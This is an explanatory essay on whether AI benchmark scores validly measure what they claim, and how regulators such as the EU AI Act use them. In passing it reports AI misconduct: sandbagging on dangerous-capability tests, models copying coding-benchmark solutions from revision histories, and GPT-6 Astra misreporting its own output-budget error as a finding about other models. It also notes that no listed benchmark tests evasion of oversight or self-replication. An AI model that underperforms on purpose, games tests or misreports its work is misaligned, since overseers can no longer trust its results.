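# Construct validity of AI benchmarks and their use in regulation

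## What a benchmark score claims, and why regulators need more from it than researchers do

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which a research community uses to compare AI models. Developers run benchmarks throughout development, put the scores in their announcements and compete for the top of public leaderboards. Governments have started to refer to benchmarks in AI law too. A score shows how many items a model got right, but people usually read it as evidence that the model can reason, understands language or is safe. Nobody can observe these properties directly. Psychologists, who had the same difficulty with personality and intelligence, call such a property a construct, and they call the degree to which a test score supports claims about it construct validity.

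GSM8K is a simple example. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced this OpenAI collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems to help diagnose why language models struggled with multi-step mathematical reasoning. A problem of this type might be: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many remain?" Scoring is by exact match on the final answer, so a model gets the point only if it finishes with 18, regardless of its working.

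*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K to separate parts of a benchmark that a headline score combines. The task is to answer math word problems in a short free response. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is exact match. The "phenomenon", the review's word for the construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can download the problems and check the scoring. But going from "the model answered 90 percent of these problems correctly" to "the model can reason mathematically in several steps" takes an inference, which can be wrong even if the 90 percent was calculated correctly. The model may have seen the problems during training, or reached the right answers through faulty reasoning.

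The further an inference goes beyond what a test measured, the more support it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) contrast a construct with a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. They imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. On this view, which is common in educational testing though not universal, whether GSM8K is valid depends on what its scores are used to claim. A benchmark that cannot support a claim about reasoning may still support a smaller one, which is a reason not to discard it.

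Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. Face validity is whether the test looks like a test of the construct, which GSM8K does. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct. GSM8K is weaker here because its grade-school word problems leave out proof, which is part of mathematical reasoning. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts how a system will perform in actual use, such as checking invoices. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting of that use. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it stays distinct from scores for different constructs, such as reading comprehension. External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings and formats. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the score. Bean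 and colleagues treat most of these as aspects of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues list construct validity as one of five kinds, but this difference in classification matters little to a regulator.

### How narrow contests became tests of general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known criticism of AI benchmarks on these grounds. Its title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The paper starts with the history of benchmarks because early ones were designed for much narrower purposes.

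In the 1960s, customers ran benchmark programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring similar testing to speech recognition and machine translation. Their Common Task Framework had a public training dataset, enrolled competitors and a referee who scored the entries. It was partly a response to the complaint that impressive theories had distracted the field from how well its systems worked. Researchers who had previously seen new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. It was feasible to assess the validity of these contests because each represented a practical job. For speech recognition, one could check whether the test speech resembled the speech the system would have to transcribe.

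Raji and colleagues argue that the field then kept competing on benchmarks but stopped tying them to a particular practical task. Their two cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks. ImageNet's creators described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and it had 20 times as many categories as the leading datasets of its day. The creators of GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE, presented them as frameworks for research on general-purpose language understanding. Researchers came to treat high scores on these benchmarks as progress toward general visual or linguistic ability, and some researchers treated them as progress toward general AI.

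Raji and colleagues fault this partly for its arbitrary choice of tasks. The items in a benchmark that tests a general ability should come from a theory of what that ability consists of. GLUE's designers instead asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds: licensing, awkward formats, and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting suite did not map the skills that language understanding requires. It omitted pragmatics (how context changes what a speaker means), and it mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world as though they were problems of the same size. ImageNet took its categories almost wholesale from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for other purposes, and ended up with classes ranging from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach".

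Calling a dataset general also makes it easy to forget the context and limits of its data. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and over 60 percent from a handful of Western countries, while China and India supplied roughly 1 percent each. Where images come from affects what counts as a correct label. Raji and colleagues cite work showing that Hindi search queries would have produced very different pictures of a "wedding", and even of "spice". GLUE covers only English, and mostly asks for judgments about single sentences or pairs of them. Neither limit would matter much if people described the datasets accurately.

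Researchers chase small leaderboard gains at the expense of understanding why a method works, and companies use the scores to sell products. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Average scores can also hide poor performance on minority groups, which a buyer or regulator would want to know about before deployment.

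Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and want people to build and present them as tests of concrete, well-scoped tasks in a known context. For broader questions about a model, they recommend other methods, including audits, adversarial testing and close analysis of errors. They reject the idea that a bigger dataset would justify the claim to generality. Theirs is a position paper about two benchmarks, and its evidence concerns how people built and advertised them. That evidence shows that nobody had good grounds for inferring general ability from the scores, though the scores may still have carried useful information.

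### Rankings hold up better than scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks (gaming, bias, poor transfer to the real world). But Hardt argues that benchmarks must have got something right, because researchers made real progress in machine learning by competing on them. Hardt thinks benchmarks put models in the right order.

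Image classification offers good evidence that model rankings can hold on a new test set. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set from the same kind of source, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent, but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows that on one easier version of the rebuilt set, none of the 13 leading models moved by more than one place.

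Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, took this much further. They built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images, but differed from it in nearly everything else. The classes were deliberately arbitrary and did not overlap with ImageNet's. The images came from a noisy crawl of the web, and no human checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data, each with the same tuning budget. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements from one design to the next were about the same. This counts against the view that ImageNet's odd choice of categories sent the field in the wrong direction, since a quite different set of odd categories would apparently have led to the same ranking.

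The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet and from roughly 40 to 60 percent on ImageNot. If a law had required 70 percent accuracy in "image recognition", the best designs would have passed on ImageNet and all nine would have failed on ImageNot.

Ranking models requires less of a benchmark than certifying a property does. A ranking depends only on which of two scores is higher, so it stays the same if a harder dataset or noisier labels lower every score together. A legal requirement depends on whether a score meets a fixed threshold and on what that threshold means. A safety inspector who knows which of five ladders is strongest still doesn't know whether it will hold a person. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, wrote in 2012 that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for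 classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat needs 99 percent or more. Salaudeen and Hardt defend benchmarks as a tool for scientific progress, but warn readers not to extend their result to benchmarks used to score a model's capabilities.

For language models, even the rankings are unreliable. Each developer trains on its own mixture of data, so some models are better prepared for a given test than others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for unrelated rankings. For the models as released, the average tau was 0.52,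 which means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about roughly one pair of models in four. Tau was only 0.55 between GSM8K and MathQA, even though both are math tests.

Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, and between GSM8K and MathQA it rose to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement for the same two math tests, with a method that needs no separate training set. So a fair amount of the disagreement seems to come from unequal preparation, as Hardt would predict.

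This makes the ranking useful again to researchers who want to choose a model and adapt it. It is less useful to a regulator, who has to judge the model the company released, not what it might become after more training. Zhang and colleagues also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks. This suggests that a high place on GSM8K is mostly a sign of a generally strong model, which makes the ranking more dependable but the label "mathematical reasoning" less informative.

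Rankings also do not reliably carry over from a benchmark to other work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on downstream tasks. A typical model moved by six or seven positions, and the top three on one list had little overlap with the top three on the other. The comparison is only descriptive, and the models include older open ones such as Pythia and OPT. Hardt does not claim that rankings carry over reliably for the current generation, either. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, which preceded his 2025 book of the same title, he concedes that the old stability does not extend to benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models to the list can reorder the leaders. Hardt defends benchmarks, but Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*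 (2026) introduces him as someone who believes they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

### What regulators already ask of benchmarks

Regulation already refers to AI benchmarks, although their problems have not been fixed. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) list the legal texts that mention benchmarks or are likely to rely on them. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, but write in their own name. Their main example is the EU AI Act, which provides for benchmarks in connection with the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15), and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk (Article 51 and Annex XIII). Early drafts of the code of practice under the Act named benchmarks as a way for developers to assess this risk. Their US examples are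 the 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework. They also expect benchmarks to matter under the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, because in their reading both require large platforms to audit their algorithms.

They then reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into nine concerns:

1. Poor collection, labeling and documentation of data. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.
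2. Weak construct validity, often because nobody defined what the benchmark should measure.
3. Neglect of social and cultural context, including who will use the results and for what.
4. Narrow scope, with most benchmarks testing text, in English, on a single occasion.
5. Commercial and competitive origins, which discourage developers from looking hard for weaknesses.
6. Gaming, from training on the test questions to deliberate underperformance on tests for dangerous capabilities.
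7. Doubtful vetting by the community, so that a benchmark becomes standard because many people cite it.
8. Fast progress in AI, which leaves benchmarks outdated or too easy.
9. The complexity of AI systems, which may hide dangers that no test designer thought of.

The list is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed citations, and kept only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, a method that will find agreement among critics. Still, their conclusion is fairly restrained. They judge quantitative benchmarks ill-suited to be the only or main basis for the assurances that policymakers want. They ask for standard methods of deciding which benchmarks to trust for a given practical use, rather than one official set of benchmarks. The Joint Research Centre's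 summary *AI benchmarking* (2025) gives policymakers the job of helping with that decision.

In other fields, this kind of work is called regulatory science, the development and checking of the tools and methods that regulators use to judge products. The US Food and Drug Administration does it for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as a protein level or the size of an organ. The agency qualifies a biomarker only for a specific context of use, meaning a stated purpose and the conditions under which the measurement counts as evidence. In its guidance, for example, the agency accepts total kidney volume, read together with age and current kidney function, for selecting drug trial participants with an inherited kidney disease who are likely to get worse. A company could not rely on that qualification to argue that a halt in kidney growth shows its drug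 works.

GSM8K has no comparable statement of accepted uses. A cautious one might accept exact-match accuracy for comparing language models on short arithmetic word problems in English, if the developer can show that the problems were absent from the training data. It would not cover a product that gives tax advice. A regulator who wanted to use the score for that product would have to produce evidence linking the score to the quality of the advice, and say what score is high enough and why.

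## Checking that a benchmark measures the property named in the law

Suppose a law forbids employers to use AI hiring tools that discriminate, and the maker of a hiring tool gives the regulator its language model's score on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. BBQ is a real benchmark with 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. Before accepting the score, the regulator has to check whether the benchmark defines discrimination as the law does, whether the questions cover it, whether the score reflects discrimination and nothing else, and whether it predicts how the tool will treat applicants. The order matters because the regulator can't judge whether the questions cover discrimination without first settling what discrimination means.

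### Is the property defined?

Only about 41 percent of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues had a widely accepted definition of what they were supposed to measure. For the review, 29 experts in machine learning and language processing read the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined the property being measured, but they judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, which means that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one.

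Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had this problem. For example, one test of "harmlessness" might count how often a model refuses to help with a crime, another might count insults, and a third might look for dangerous medical advice. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the third. If a law required only that models be harmless, all three tests would match its wording, so a developer could decide what "harmless" meant by choosing among them.

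In many countries, discrimination law covers both employers who treat people differently because of their sex or ethnicity and employers whose apparently neutral practices put one group at a disadvantage. The BBQ benchmark, which tests whether a model gives stereotyped answers about fictional people, is somewhat relevant to the first kind of discrimination but hardly relevant to the second.

Some properties also have several parts. In the review, 61.2 percent of benchmarks defined their construct as a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which include recognizing what a user wants and producing output in the right format. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. This is especially useful to a regulator, because a good average can hide failure in the one part the law covers. Where there is no agreed definition, they suggest at least stating what does not count, for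 example that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning. Guidance on hiring tools could likewise state that a model does not count as fair just because it declines to discuss applicants.

Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Some of this evidence was fairly weak, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. About a third of the papers compared their results with those from another benchmark of a similar property, and about a third compared them with human performance.

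The reviewers did not always agree. In a random sample of 46 papers that were each reviewed twice, the mean kappa across 30 questions was 0.524. Kappa measures agreement beyond what random answers would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that two reviewers gave the same answer for about 76 percent of papers. That is moderate agreement, and most papers had only one primary reviewer, so the decimals in the review's percentages are not reliable. The review also covers only papers from leading academic conferences between 2018 and 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, some of which a regulator is likely to encounter.

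### Do the items cover it?

Even a well-defined property can be much broader than the questions meant to test it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in the evidence available under the EU AI Act. The Act's Code of Practice turns the duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose models into more concrete commitments. It distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its interface and setting make possible). *Bench-2-CoP* lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should evaluate, from offensive hacking to discriminatory bias.

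They then collected the questions from six benchmarks. Five of these appear in the public documents of leading AI developers. They added the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

| Benchmark | Questions | What it tests |
|---|---:|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Knowledge in 57 subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Common sense |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | A range of difficult tasks |
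| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge and reasoning |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Resistance to common falsehoods |

A language model sorted all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 categories together made up about 7 percent. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. A developer could therefore get full marks on all six benchmarks without providing any evidence about these three capabilities, which are central to the fear of losing control of AI.

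The number of questions does not show how well a benchmark covers a category. A regulator might learn more about self-replication from a dozen tasks in which a model tries to copy itself to another computer than from 10,000 multiple-choice questions. No fixed set of questions can cover affordances, because they depend on the product built around the model. The total of 194,955 questions probably includes practice questions supplied with MMLU for training, since MMLU's actual test has only about 14,000.

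The study's finding of zero coverage has several limits. Prandi and colleagues checked their sorting model against 597 questions that human experts had labeled. But a sample from these six benchmarks is unlikely to include many questions about self-replication, so the check is weak evidence that the model would recognize one. They also left out specialized tests of dangerous capabilities, such as those from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, which appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. They excluded coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although a model would need to write code to develop AI autonomously. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of benchmarks. The Code also went through several drafts, so a regulator should compare the 22 categories with the final text before using the percentages.

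The study still supports a narrower conclusion, that these six benchmarks cannot serve alone as evidence for the Code's full list of risks.

The way designers pick items can also cause poor coverage. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3 percent of benchmarks used only readily available data, and another 27 percent used some. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

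### Does it measure only that property?

A model can get a good score on BBQ for the wrong reason. Half of the benchmark's questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might say that a man and a woman took the physics exam, then ask who failed. The correct answer is "not enough information", and a model that picks the woman may be relying on a stereotype. But a model that has learned to recognize such questions, and that this is usually the answer, will do well whether or not it would treat men and women equally when ranking job applications.

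The other half of BBQ's questions supply the missing facts, for example that the man failed and the woman passed. A model that always answers "not enough information" gets these questions wrong, but a model can get them right through careful reading. BBQ also has a bias score, which measures whether a model's wrong answers tend to follow stereotypes. On the questions with missing information, the formula multiplies this score by the error rate, so a model that notices the missing information every time gets a bias score of zero.

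A regulator could test for this by adding questions with the same structure but no social groups, such as "A red car and a blue car were parked outside. Which one broke down?" If models' scores on these questions closely track their BBQ scores, BBQ may mostly measure the ability to detect missing information. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for any secondary skill a benchmark requires, which can include formatting. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1 percent required structured output, which can be difficult for a model that could otherwise answer correctly.

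General ability is a more pervasive confounder. Prandi and colleagues recount that researchers in 2024 found that general capability and scale often explained high scores on safety benchmarks, a problem they called "safetywashing". Such a benchmark lacks what testing specialists call discriminant validity, and a developer could use it to present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety.

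A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with general ability. More capable models may make fewer factual errors, and a law against factual errors could reasonably give them credit for that. The correlation is a problem when the law is about misuse or loss of control, because greater ability can increase those dangers. A regulator needs to know whether the safety score adds anything to the results of a general ability test.

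Statistical models can help to check what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from two existing approaches. Psychologists use latent factor models, which infer a few hidden abilities from the pattern of scores on many tests. When these are applied to language models, the main "ability" they find often mostly reflects size, the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size. A recent version first compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and predicts from those, but it doesn't allow for measurement error. It therefore treats quirks of particular benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, as part of a model's ability.

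Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model". In simplified form, it has two steps:

- Ability = the effect of size + other differences between models
- Benchmark score = the effect of ability + measurement error

If two language models are the same size but one does better on ten different mathematics tests, the statistical model would attribute much of the difference to mathematical ability. The difference can't be due to size, and an error in one answer key could not explain all ten results.

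Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. After allowing for complexity, the model fitted the data better than the latent factor models did, and it removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

This is a promising way to look for safetywashing, but the thesis did not isolate safety. Its data came from Big Bench Hard, whose tasks mostly test reasoning. The method also needs each model's size, which leading developers rarely publish, though a regulator could demand it. Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks will together give a reliable estimate, but that requires them to have different flaws. Averaging ten bias benchmarks will not remove a flaw they all share, such as rewarding a model for spotting trick questions.

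### Does it predict performance in use?

A benchmark can pass the first three checks and still poorly predict how a system will perform at work. The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, tested six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

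In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded each piece of work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of them on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an output budget, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

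A single index can hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but below it on software engineering (164 to 167). A regulator concerned with software who relied on the overall score would have picked the wrong leader.

Epoch's results come from one employer and a small set of tasks. The earlier round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so failing one task completely instead of fully succeeding would lower a model's average by nine points. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes the average a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The index probably separates strong models from weak ones much better than it separates leading models from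 each other, but a comparison among leading models provides little evidence about that.

Benchmarks built from professional tasks come closer to real use, but they disagree widely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them in February 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
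| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Digital work from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |

Depending on the benchmark, a regulator might have concluded that AI could do 4, 30 or 74 percent of professional work. The scores also go out of date quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best result on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16.1 percent by July.

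In all three benchmarks, a model gets one set of instructions and submits one result. Real clients change their minds, answer questions and ask for revisions. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but mainly as assistants that carry out isolated tasks. They do not think even a very high score would show that AI could take over a whole job.

Scores can also be too low. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour and little of the relevant software for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. The testers later extended the time and added software. Which kind of error matters more depends on the law. If a law requires reliable performance, a score that is too high could let a bad product through, but if it restricts dangerous capabilities, the greater risk is a score that is too low because of poor tools.

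The regulator could check BBQ directly by building the same hiring tool around several language models with different BBQ scores and submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. If the models with better BBQ scores do not treat the paired applications more equally, the maker cannot use BBQ as evidence that its tool complies with the law.

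## Checking that the score is sound and will stay sound

Even if BBQ passed that test, the regulator would still have to check whether its scores were accurate. A benchmark can measure the property named in the law and still have mistakes in its answer key, or questions that models saw during training. Its score can also move by several points depending on the choice of questions or the wording of the instructions. Researchers following a general trend can tolerate these problems, but a company scoring close to a legal cut-off can't, because they could change which side it falls on.

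### Faulty questions and leaked answers

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI coding for about 18 months. OpenAI had a purpose close to regulation in mind for it, because skill at software engineering helped determine whether a model had reached the "medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

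The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes only if the new code passes every test in a set the model can't see. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version.

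SWE-bench Verified still contained faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and that 59.4 percent of these problems had material flaws. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. In one problem, any solution failed unless it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for things outside the task, such as two further bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

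About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, have these flaws. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, so a score much above that is suspect. This ceiling is rough, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. The engineers also did not check the other 362 problems, where the more likely fault is a test that accepts bad code. Scores below that ceiling were already doubtful, because OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score.

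The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data. One of the 31 tasks required a new parameter that its description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem over 15 turns, varying the approach each time. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

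Such a probe can show that a model has seen some of the answers, but not how many points they added, and a negative result doesn't rule out that the model has seen them. Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions gives a better idea of the size of the effect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding benchmarks. Models did much better on the problems most similar to training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent. Some of the gap may be because common types of problem are also easier. The method also requires access to training data, which outside researchers rarely have but a regulator could demand.

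OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

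Leading models had improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on the public tasks in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes came from lenient tests, which can accept an incomplete fix. But most of the broken tasks had faults that should have made them harder, so models probably also benefited from lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

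Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail. The trail would record how reviewers checked the questions, which hidden requirements the tests impose and what the designers did to limit leaks. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. A regulator could require this trail before accepting a score. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks removed.

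*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a newer coding benchmark, has better quality control. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks specifically for testing AI. Before release, each task's grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to the unchanged code. Nearly half the tasks also came with extra solutions, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, which the grader had to classify correctly. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination.

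Governments can keep questions private too. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that tests models on data it keeps private, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The program will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose problems are mostly unpublished. A regulator who relies on private questions should therefore let independent experts inspect them in confidence.

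### Saturation

FrontierMath also shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 was then saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

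The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a revision in June corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Even if all 19 had been impossible before, the revision would explain at most 38 points of the increase, so most of it was real progress.

This took 14 months, whereas the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Even voluntary guidance is slow. NIST opened a 60-day comment period on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, and an international group of government AI institutes was still citing the draft in July. A law proposed in July 2025 to cover any model that solved half of Tier 4 would have applied to no model at first. By the time it passed, the cut-off might have been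 too low to single out the most advanced models.

Whether saturation matters depends on what the law is for. Nearly every experienced driver could pass a driving test, but it still keeps some bad drivers off the road. A saturated benchmark can likewise serve as a minimum standard, provided its questions are sound. But it can't identify the most capable models, so it doesn't suit a law that gives extra duties to their developers.

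A regulator can detect saturation by checking whether the gaps between the leading models' scores are larger than the uncertainty in those scores. The gaps may be too small even when scores are well below 100 percent, especially if many questions are faulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Such saturation was only somewhat less common in newer benchmarks, affecting 42.9 percent of those under two years old and 54.5 percent of those over five.

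In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a simple model explains why benchmarks wear out:

- Usefulness of a question = closeness of its difficulty to the ability of the best models × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0 for a question that nobody has seen to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. A question that every leading model gets right, or that every one gets wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest ones, which only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect the cost of replacement questions to rise at an increasing rate, though they assume this in their model rather than deriving it.

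Test makers can avoid part of this cost in mathematics, because people can recognize a correct proof without having found one first. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from a public collection and had a computer program check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. The same model could score 97.6 percent or 3 percent on "frontier mathematics", depending on the test. Few properties that interest lawmakers can be checked automatically, and no computer program can prove, for example, that a chatbot gives harmless advice.

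### Sampling error

Suppose a law gives extra duties to any developer whose model scores at least 65 percent on a certain kind of question, and a model scores 65 percent on a 500-question benchmark. Another 500 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about four points either way, from 61 to 69 percent.

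This matters near the cut-off. A model that would score 63 percent on an endless supply of such questions would still reach 65 percent on nearly one in five tests of this length. Adding questions narrows the interval slowly, and it would take roughly 8,700 to bring it down to one point either way. With only 43 questions, as in the revised Tier 4, a score of 65 percent would have an interval of about 14 points either way.

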